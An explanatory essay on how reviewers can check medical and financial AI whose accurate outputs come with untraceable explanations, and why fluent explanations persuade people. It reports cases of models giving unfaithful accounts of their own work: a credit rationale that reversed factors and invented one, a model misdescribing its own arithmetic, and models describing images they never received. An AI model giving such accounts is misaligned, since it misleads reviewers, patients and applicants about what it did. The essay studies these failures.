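# Accurate medical and financial AI with explanations that cannot be traced: how to check them and why they convince

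## What an untraceable explanation is and what a reviewer has to decide

Artificial intelligence systems that diagnose disease, score loan applicants or forecast markets often come with an explanation, such as a ranked list of the measurements behind a diagnosis or a paragraph of reasons for a credit score. A specialist can usually connect these reasons to accepted biology or economics. Some explanations, however, read well and accompany accurate outputs but match no known biological pathway or economic theory, or turn out not to describe what the model did. These explanations are untraceable, and a reviewer, such as a hospital committee, a bank's model-validation team or a journal referee, has to decide how to treat them.

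Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, looks for Alzheimer's disease in DNA fragments that circulate in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the length of the fragments drove most of the model's decisions. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to chemical marks on DNA, called methylation, but not to fragment length. A biological explanation is easy to propose, since fragment length reflects how a cell packed its DNA and how it died. But the paper leaves open whether length tracks the disease or correlates with something about how people collected the data. A simple classifier that used only fragment lengths scored an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.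 Even the classifier's accuracy is uncertain, because with so few people the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.95.

The financial case is a credit-risk system described in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026). The system combines several models and reached an AUROC of 0.954 on test data. It computes how much each input contributed to the score, and a language model turns those contributions into prose. Although the language model had tight instructions and received only the top few factors, it produced a rationale that reversed the direction of three of the four factors it named, left out the most important one, and added a factor that was not in its input. One example can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that an applicant could get a correct score with wrong reasons for it.

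Goodfire's account is probably right about the model, but it doesn't settle the biological question. A reviewer can reject the credit paragraph without checking its economics.

### The kinds of explanation a reviewer meets

Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning the model or a second method produces them after the output. Explanations of clinical and credit models are usually feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to the output. SHAP computes these scores by comparing the model's predictions with and without an input, across combinations of the other inputs. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the original model's predictions for inputs similar to the case being explained. For medical scans, the scores are shown as a heat map over the image.

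Language models give written explanations for their answers. These include the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers rely heavily on this text. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,000 recent papers centred on chain of thought and counted those whose method or safety argument fails if the text is not a true record of the model's computation. These included 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%) and 3 of the 13 papers in law and finance.

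Researchers can also explain a model's answer by studying its internals, as Goodfire did. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's dense internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers label the features and measure which ones affected the answer. In Pleiades, nine features accounted for most of the classification, and all nine tracked fragment length. This method gets closer to the model's computation than any explanation the model writes about itself, but the researchers' labels can be wrong.

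### Three questions that one paragraph can blur

A fluent explanation can combine three claims without separating them: that the output is right, that the model reached it in the way described, and that the mechanism described exists in the world. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub, gives an example. Suppose a system flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and an attribution tool lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. A clinician will naturally take this to mean that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure and that the patient needs urgent treatment. The tool measured only how the blood pressure reading raised the model's score. The pressure may be low because of a new heart drug, and the attribution would look the same.

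So the reviewer has to ask separately:

- Is the output accurate? Patient outcomes answer this.
- Is the explanation faithful to the model? Experiments on the model answer this.
- Is the claimed mechanism true of the world? Medicine or economics has to answer this, and no amount of poking at the model will do instead.

Researchers who use attributions carefully do not treat them as proof that a feature causes the outcome. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* applied SHAP to hospital records and warns that its attributions do not establish that any feature causes sepsis.

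In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) used simulated patients, so they knew what caused kidney disease in their data. Diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys. Smoking raises blood pressure, which damages the kidneys, and older age also raises the risk. They trained a model on data from 20,000 of these patients, leaving out whether they had diabetes. On 100,000 new simulated patients, the model reached an AUROC of 0.80, with well-calibrated probabilities.

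SHAP ranked insulin first. It ranked smoking last, even though smoking is a real cause, because blood pressure already carried the same information. It also showed older age lowering the risk of kidney disease, when age actually raises it. This happened because the data included only hospital patients. Age and kidney disease both put people in hospital, so younger patients were more likely than older ones to be there because of kidney disease.

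The model's predictions were good, and the attributions reasonably described the patterns it had learned. But a doctor who mistook the plot for an explanation of the disease might stop prescribing insulin, which would probably harm patients without protecting their kidneys. Sceptics could also misread the age result, since a factor pointing the "wrong" way does not prove that a model is broken.

### Faithful, plausible, traceable

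An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the model's output, and plausible if readers find it convincing. These terms come largely from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer is right. They think that plausible and unfaithful may be the worst combination, and give the example of a judge who assumes that the reasons attached to a reoffending score are what produced it. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

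Rizzo and colleagues (2025) apply the pair to biomedicine, splitting an explanation into evidence from the model and interpretation, the meaning a person gives that evidence. In the sepsis case, the model produced only the blood pressure score, which is evidence. The story of the falling pressure is interpretation.

Researchers disagree about how much an explanation may leave out before it stops being faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a text which omits some influence on the answer may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any readable account compresses the computation. Barez and colleagues ask for all the causally important steps, but not every internal step. That seems about the right standard for a reviewer. A credit rationale is misleading if it omits the main driver of the decision, but only incomplete if it omits a minor factor. Faithfulness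 is harder to measure than to define. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still calls it an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

An explanation is traceable if each step can be followed back to an input the model used and to evidence that exists independently of the model.

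An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. CHAI's article describes a brain-scan model that classified an image correctly. An attribution tool called ReX revealed that the model had relied on the patient's eyeball. ReX's explanation is faithful, but no radiologist would find it a convincing reason to diagnose a tumour, and no outside evidence supports it.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of an explanation that is only plausible. The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, how a housing crisis would move the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. It predicted that the rate would rise because frightened investors rush into safe assets. This sounds plausible because "flight to safety" is a familiar phrase, but the reasoning is backwards, since the rush into bills raises their prices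 and lowers the rate. The researchers also tested the model's reports about itself. They had it weight the topics behind its forecasts of fourteen economic quantities, then compared those weights with contributions they measured inside the network. They found no significant correlation for four of the fourteen, including the Treasury bill rate.

An explanation that is traceable but not faithful is easier to miss, because each step in it can be verified. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined a calculation with something like a lookup table of approximate sums. When asked for its method, it described carrying digits, as taught in school. Every step it described is correct arithmetic on the right numbers, but the description omits the lookup. Similarly, suppose someone attributes a high score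 from the simulated kidney model to the patient's smoking, when insulin contributed most to it. The explanation can be traced, because the record shows the smoking and the medical literature supports the link to kidney damage, but it misdescribes how the model reached the score. If it is written in laboratory jargon, the patient will not find it plausible either.

### Four possible findings, and the tests between them

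Once an output has proved accurate, its explanation can be one of four things. It may describe a link that specialists already accept, such as the one between high blood pressure and kidney damage. It may point to a new mechanism, as perhaps with the heart-tracing pattern in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning* (2026). It may reveal a shortcut, a pattern like the eyeball that predicts the answer for reasons unrelated to the disease or the economics. Or it may be a story that a person or language model fitted to the answer afterwards. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (2026), a review of automated searches for trading signals, calls the financial version "narrative overfitting", in which a plausible rationale makes a spurious correlation look better supported than it is. Language models can now write up such rationales as finance papers in bulk.

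| Findings to tell apart | Test |
|---|---|
| Story or recognised mechanism | Ablation: remove or alter the cited factor and see whether the output changes |
| Story or shortcut | Ablation: a shortcut moves the output, and a factor that figures only in the story does not |
| Story or new mechanism | Ablation, then a fresh prediction from the claimed mechanism, checked on new data |
| Shortcut or recognised mechanism | External validation: data from places or periods that played no part in building the model |
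| Shortcut or new mechanism | External validation with the suspected confounders measured, then an experiment |
| Recognised or new mechanism | A search of the literature, with specialists |

Ablation comes first because the other checks are pointless if an explanation fails it. *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) tests a stock-market timing model published by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou. The model performed well using 12,000 features derived from 15 predictors, even though it could learn from as little as 12 months of data at a time. Nagel altered the predictors so that they lost most of their predictive content but kept their persistence and their swings in volatility. The strategy still earned nearly the same abnormal returns, which is evidence against the appealing explanation that the model extracted complex signals from the predictors.

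The reason is mechanical. With more features than months, the forecast is a weighted sum of the last twelve monthly returns,

forecast = w₁ × (latest return) + w₂ × (the one before) + … + w₁₂ × (the oldest),

and the weights depend on how closely each month's predictors resemble today's. Predictors move slowly, so recent months resemble today most, and the model ends up buying after the market has risen. Nagel then fed it artificial returns that tended to reverse. It placed the same kind of bets and lost money. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, trace the success to something simpler still, the historical average return, and find that the forecasting power vanishes once they centre the predictors on their means. The two papers differ about what the model rests on. They agree that it is not the economic content of the predictors.

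That disagreement is typical when an explanation fails. The accurate output is still based on something, and the reviewer has to make a separate finding about what that is.

The reviewer next tests the model on data from elsewhere, to expose shortcuts that work only with one hospital's scanner or in one decade's market. This test would miss a factor like insulin, which would predict kidney disease in almost any hospital because people with diabetes take insulin everywhere. The reviewer therefore also has to ask what the factor might be standing in for. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of models that predict gangrene of the gallbladder, asks this about low blood potassium or sodium, which SHAP had picked out and which was present in 87.7% of the gangrenous cases and 48.1% of the others. The review does not call this a newly discovered risk factor, because the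 association may reflect how ill the patients already were, their treatment, one centre's measuring habits, or the timing of the blood test.

The literature search belongs after these steps. A reviewer who starts with it will often find a paper that supports the cited factor, but still won't know whether the model relied on that factor. If the search finds nothing, a reason isn't true just because it is believable. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) repeats a New York Times story about a firm whose customers almost always repaid their credit if they bought felt pads for their furniture, but often did not if they bought chrome-skull car accessories. It is easy to believe that careful people protect their floors and pay their bills, but no economic theory covers felt pads. If a factor like that survives ablation and outside data, it is a candidate for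 a new mechanism. In medicine, an experiment can then test it. Nobody can rerun the market, so the nearest substitute in finance is to record a prediction and compare it with later returns.

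## Why fluent and coherent explanations persuade reviewers

Reviewers usually judge an explanation by reading it and asking whether it makes sense. This works fairly well with human authors, because someone who doesn't understand a subject usually struggles to write a coherent page about it. But language models can write coherent explanations of wrong answers as easily as of right ones. In several experiments, a written explanation made people more willing to accept a model's answer even when it was wrong.

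### What a written explanation adds to an answer

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, asked 623 people without medical training to identify melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Each participant judged 12 photographs, with and without the help of a model that was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some groups also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that could read images. The table shows how many percentage points participants' accuracy changed with the model's help.

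| Shown with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations look best in the last column only because the model was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, written explanations would do more harm than good once the model was wrong in more than about 42% of cases. The middle column should matter more to a reviewer, since her job is to catch the model's errors.

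GPT-4V rarely invented clinical signs, but more often applied real textbook criteria to features that were faint or only partly there. When the model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A dermatologist can judge whether the mismatch is large enough to matter, but someone who has just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign will probably see some in the mole. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT account of the study, Zewe adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

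Medical training does not remove the effect. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students assess 80 chest X-rays each. The participants had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. A model suggested one finding for each image, such as pneumonia, and the researchers chose the images so that 70% of the suggestions were correct. Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map as well, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had already rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct.

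Across all cases, participants were about equally accurate with the four formats. When the suggestion was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Written explanations misled people most when they contained relatively many correct facts. Participants who saw such an explanation were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than when they had no explanation. So a reviewer can check an explanation sentence by sentence, find little to object to, and still approve a wrong answer.

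Participants preferred the written explanations and rated them the most useful. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. Reviewers' own opinions are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Explanations raised the share of correct advice participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns that the gain does not show that people got better at telling good advice from bad. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a survey of earlier experiments, found that the mere presence of an explanation can raise trust, in one case regardless of its quality. It argues that an explanation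 helps only if the reader can use it to verify the answer, and most explanations don't allow this.

### Why an easy explanation feels true

Psychologists described several of the habits that make fluent explanations persuasive long before language models existed. One is mistaking ease of reading for truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or harder to read against the background. People judged the harder ones true at about chance level and the easy ones true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. Readers may well make the same mistake with a clearly worded explanation, which is also easy to read.

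People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets. Participants then wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much stronger for mechanisms than for facts or film plots. A reviewer who has just read about a biological pathway is in the same position as a participant before the writing exercise. She could test her understanding by closing the document and writing down how each step leads to the next.

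Explaining an event also makes it seem more likely. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977) gave people the case histories of real psychiatric patients and asked them to explain a later event in a patient's life, such as a suicide. The researchers then revealed that they had made up the event and that nobody knew what had become of the patient. Participants still rated the event as more likely than people who had not explained it did. The effect also appeared when participants knew from the start that the event was hypothetical.

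Those participants composed their own explanations. Reviewers usually read one, but they also compose their own. Anyone who hears that buying felt pads predicts loan repayment will think of a reason within seconds and then find the correlation easier to believe.

Xu and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their experiment. A heat map needs interpreting, while a written explanation arrives as a complete story, and a phrase such as "irregular border" may make the reader see an irregular border. This is plausible, but they compared whole formats and did not test the mechanism separately. (An explanation of why explanations persuade deserves the same suspicion as any other.)

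An explanation's length alone affects how convincing it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people, each of whom saw a language model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions. Most participants could not have answered the exam questions alone. They read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was correct. One set of experiments varied the explanation's length. For one of the models, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

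People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons, both close to guessing. With the models' ordinary explanations, it was about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

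The researchers partly fixed this by keeping only the responses in which the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates were then better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An honest "I am not sure" at the beginning of an explanation may matter more to readers than the reasons that follow.

### Why some experts resist

The dermatology study also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task. They saw photographs of various skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, with help from a model that was right about 79% of the time. This help raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong predictions barely reduced that accuracy, whatever the format. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, reports his interpretation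 that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced readers treat it as part of the evidence.

That is probably right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the headlines suggest. Without the model, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. A doctor who would have been wrong anyway gets the same score if she copies the model's wrong answer, so the scores can't show whether she copied it.

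The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the model more. Participants counted as deferential if they were right only when the model was right. This measure has the same weakness, because people who cannot diagnose the difficult cases alone will count as deferential even if they ignore the model. For the same reason, it is not very surprising that deferential people started out less accurate.

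The doctors were no more accurate with written explanations than with the bare prediction. Their accuracy rose 17.7 points with the explanations and 25.8 points without them, although this difference could be chance. The explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, which has some value in a clinic.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a more worrying result, closer to a reviewer's problem. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw a standard model's predictions for some patients and a deliberately biased model's predictions for others. Half of the clinicians also saw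 heat maps.

One biased model assigned a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The heat maps were therefore roughly faithful to the model, and they showed a shortcut that any clinician should reject.

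| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 |
| Standard model, heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 |
| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done nothing. Fluent prose can't explain this result, because heat maps are images. To benefit from them, a clinician had to notice that the colours lay outside the lungs, work out what the model was using instead, and distrust a prediction that may have seemed reasonable for an 80-year-old. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased, so most had no particular reason to look for signs of bias in the heat maps.

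Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the most favorable result for written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4 output as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a chain of thought. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer, and 9.7 points more accurate than those with the list.

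The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find the model's mistakes. Their figures for how often radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first one when it gave a list, support only part of this conclusion.

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Short answer | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
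| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown the chain of thought followed wrong diagnoses far less often than those shown the list, but just as often as those shown the short answer. The list seems to have led radiologists to follow wrong diagnoses more often, perhaps because five named options look like a complete set. These results give little evidence that the chain of thought helped anyone catch an error.

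The chain-of-thought format had an advantage partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (right in 80% of cases) than when it gave a short answer (75%). The format still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct. It no longer had one when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, but this also removed the cases where the format could have made the most difference. With 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, the groups may also have differed in skill by chance.

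The second row of the table should concern a reviewer most. When the chain of thought was incorrect but led to the right diagnosis, radiologists followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the chain of thought was correct. They evidently judged the diagnosis without scrutinizing the reasons. This may be harmless for a radiologist treating a patient, but a reviewer who has to approve the reasons cannot judge only the diagnosis.

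Other studies of specialists have mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that explanations helped a group of 76 dermatologists. In the larger of its two experiments, their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cancerous and harmless moles, was 77.8% with predictions alone and 81.0% with explanations as well, but 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

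The design of the explanations may account for the dermatologists' gain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system of the same type, which names the characteristics of melanoma it finds and outlines each one on the image. A dermatologist can then check the outlined area for that characteristic. In that study, explanations also raised dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their diagnoses, but the extra trust is beneficial only if it goes to correct predictions.

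These results are fairly consistent with the idea that expertise helps mainly by letting reviewers reach their own answer. The radiologists could read the scans and reject most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. The lay participants had little knowledge to compare with a written explanation, so they moved towards it. Jabbour's clinicians could diagnose most patients alone, but a plausible prediction still misled them, so expertise in the disease is not enough if reviewers don't expect the model to fail.

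The model's error rate also matters. When the model in an experiment is nearly always right, participants do better by trusting it, so explanations that increase trust will look helpful. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case because its participants saw only correct advice, as the paper acknowledges. Its design could not have revealed misplaced trust, whatever effect the explanations had on accuracy.

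### Loan decisions and AI reviewers

There is much less evidence from finance. None of these experiments tested investors, loan officers or auditors. The closest is *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), in which participants decided on loan applications with advice from a model. They were not required to have lending experience. Without an explanation, participants followed 62.0% of the model's wrong recommendations. With explanations based on the applicant's features, the rate was almost the same, at 62.5%. When the explanation was a forecast of each decision's outcome, they followed 70.9%.

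A forecast of the outcome seems to have persuaded people more than the reasons did, even though it hardly explains the recommendation and just restates it with numbers.

Professional lenders might not do better than these participants. A radiologist can often see for herself that a diagnosis is wrong, but a financial reviewer seldom has an independent answer to compare with the model's, because a loan takes months or years to go bad and even a good trading signal loses money much of the time. In this respect, an analyst reading about a new trading signal may be closer to the lay people judging moles than to the radiologists.

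Some organisations will want to have another AI system do the reading. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with training in AI six patient cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted a clinically significant error in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a rating averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

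The result is encouraging, but the trial tested the benchmark figure and the AI reviewers' ratings together, so the ratings may explain only part of it. The AI reviewers also rated the accuracy of the recommendations, and a model that can spot a wrong diagnosis may not be able to spot a false account of how another model reached a correct diagnosis.

Presentation can also influence AI reviewers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers containing lists and padded them with rephrased copies of the same items. Two of the three language models they tested as judges preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. When grading answers to simple maths questions, however, GPT-4 accepted wrong ones in 14 of 20 trials, including for questions it could solve by itself. It failed in only 3 of 20 when the researchers had it solve each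 problem before seeing the answers and then gave it its own solution for reference.

These models are far weaker than current ones, and 20 trials is a small sample. Still, the problem and the remedy look similar to those in the human experiments, where readers who started from someone else's reasoning tended to repeat its mistakes.

### What a convinced reviewer is worth

A reviewer's approval can be weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of a model's explanations are faithful, and that faithful explanations convince reviewers 90% of the time and unfaithful ones 80% of the time. These reviewers have some ability to tell the two apart, but only about 72% of the explanations they approve would be faithful, compared with 70% of all the explanations.

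Out of 1,000 explanations, 700 are faithful and 630 of those convince the reviewer. Of the 300 unfaithful ones, 240 convince her. The probability that a convincing explanation is faithful is therefore

630 / (630 + 240) ≈ 72%.

Before she read it, the probability was 70%. Now replace the reviewer with an experiment on the model that faithful explanations pass 90% of the time and unfaithful ones only 20% of the time. The probability after a pass is

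630 / (630 + 60) ≈ 91%.

The reviewer and the experiment approve the same number of faithful explanations, but the experiment is more informative because it approves fewer unfaithful ones. An approval multiplies the odds that an explanation is faithful, which start at 7 to 3, by the ratio of the approval rate for faithful explanations to the rate for unfaithful ones. This ratio is 90/80 = 1.125 for the reviewer and 90/20 = 4.5 for the experiment.

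It would take 13 reviewers, all convinced and all judging independently, to provide as much evidence as one pass in the experiment. But they would not be independent, because a fluent explanation appeals to all of them for the same reasons, so a committee's unanimous approval may provide little more evidence than one member's.

A reviewer's rejection of an explanation carries more information than her approval, so a committee should give it more weight. In the example, she rejects 130 explanations, of which 70 are faithful, so a rejection lowers the probability that an explanation is faithful from 70% to 54%. That drop is too small to settle the question.

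The radiologists' results allow a similar calculation with real numbers, for the diagnosis instead of the explanation. When GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, the first was right 65% of the time. Even on the most favourable pair of figures, where radiologists followed 87.7% of the right diagnoses and 63.3% of the wrong ones, their agreement raises the probability that the diagnosis is right only to 72%. With the chain of thought, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses much less often, so their agreement raises the probability from 80% to about 92%.

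These experiments did not measure how often faithful and unfaithful explanations convince reviewers. The closest figures are radiologists' rates of agreement with correct diagnoses, which were 90.8% when the chain of thought was correct and 94.0% when it was incorrect. They suggest that a radiologist's agreement is almost no guide to the quality of the reasons, although the researchers had asked for a diagnosis, not a judgment of the reasons.

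### Reviewing without being persuaded

Reviewers should write down their own judgement before they read the explanation. For a loan, they should look at the application and list the factors that ought to decide it. For a new biomarker, they should list what else could separate the patients from the healthy people in the data. They can then compare the explanation with their list. The list is much harder to write honestly once they have read the explanation.

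Some evidence suggests that reviewers may defer more to a model when they see its prediction before making their own judgment. Xu and colleagues had some participants judge each image before seeing the model's prediction and others see the prediction first. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19.0 percentage points higher when the prediction came first. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders in either group.

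A drawback is that someone who has committed to an answer may ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors most when they arrived early, and barely helped once doctors had formed a hypothesis. This is a serious objection in a clinic, where the aim is the best diagnosis. It matters less in a review, where the aim is to find out whether the explanation deserves approval, and a later test can override a stubborn reviewer's judgment.

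The explanation should also be short and include the model's level of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues' results support both recommendations, since longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Where possible, the explanation should point to something the reviewer can inspect, such as a region of a scan or a line in a credit file. In Kayser's experiment, when the explanation's quality matched that of the suggestion, participants were 7.1 percentage points more accurate with written explanations and heat maps together than with written explanations alone.

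Organisations should regularly mix explanations written for wrong answers into the genuine explanations that reviewers check. They can take old cases with known outcomes and ask the language model that writes the genuine explanations to argue for a wrong answer in its usual style and at its usual length. Reviewers should know that such cases exist but not which ones they are. Organisations must keep these test cases out of live decisions.

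A second kind of planted case pairs a right answer with wrong reasons. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers kept the model's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the scores for how much each feature had contributed, and had experts check that none of the shuffled explanations happened to be clinically plausible. They then showed clinicians ten such cases without telling them that the explanations had been shuffled. A clinician who accepts the original and shuffled versions equally readily is responding to the dose. In a review of language-model explanations, the planted reasons would have to be plausible, because reviewers need practice with wrong reasons that are persuasive.

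The trials by Qazi and Jabbour used planted errors to measure how well clinicians performed, which shows that the method is practical. They did not test whether regular exposure to planted errors makes reviewers more careful. It might, or it might make reviewers suspicious of everything, and they would then approve fewer explanations, good or bad.

The organisation therefore has to record both how often reviewers approve sound explanations and how often they approve planted bad ones. A reviewer who rejects 90% of the planted explanations is not telling good from bad if she also rejects 90% of the sound ones. The two recorded rates can replace the made-up 90% and 80% in the calculation above.

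A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch planted explanations. If they catch 10 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 27% to 73%. With 50 of 100, it narrows to about 40% to 60%. Most committees will need to pool results across reviewers and months to get a useful estimate. They should start again when the model changes, because a newer model may write more persuasive explanations for its wrong answers.

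## Finding out what an accurate output rests on

A model that explains its reading of a chest X-ray describes something in the image. If it gives the same reading when the image is missing, that description can't be the reason for the reading, and nobody needs to check whether it is good radiology. A reviewer should therefore find out where the accuracy comes from before spending time on the explanation. Anyone can do this by deleting the image file, running the model again and counting the correct answers, and a fluent explanation can't influence the result.

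The checks go in this order:

1. Withhold the input that the explanation describes and see how much accuracy survives.
2. Look for shortcuts in the input.
3. If a language model is forecasting past events, find out whether it remembers the outcomes.
4. Test the model on new sites and dates.

Testing a model with an input withheld may take an afternoon, while waiting for new data can take years. Results on new data are also hard to interpret without that test. If a model does just as well without X-rays, its accuracy at a new hospital is not evidence that it can read them.

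### Withholding the input

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about images without attaching the images. Instead of asking for the missing image, models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which now have newer successors, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most of the models described details of the missing images 90% to 100% of the time.

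The models invented specific details. GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked about the same missing tissue slide. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It diagnosed disease more often than it reported normal results, and its common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload fails, a hospital could get an alarming report on a scan the model never received.

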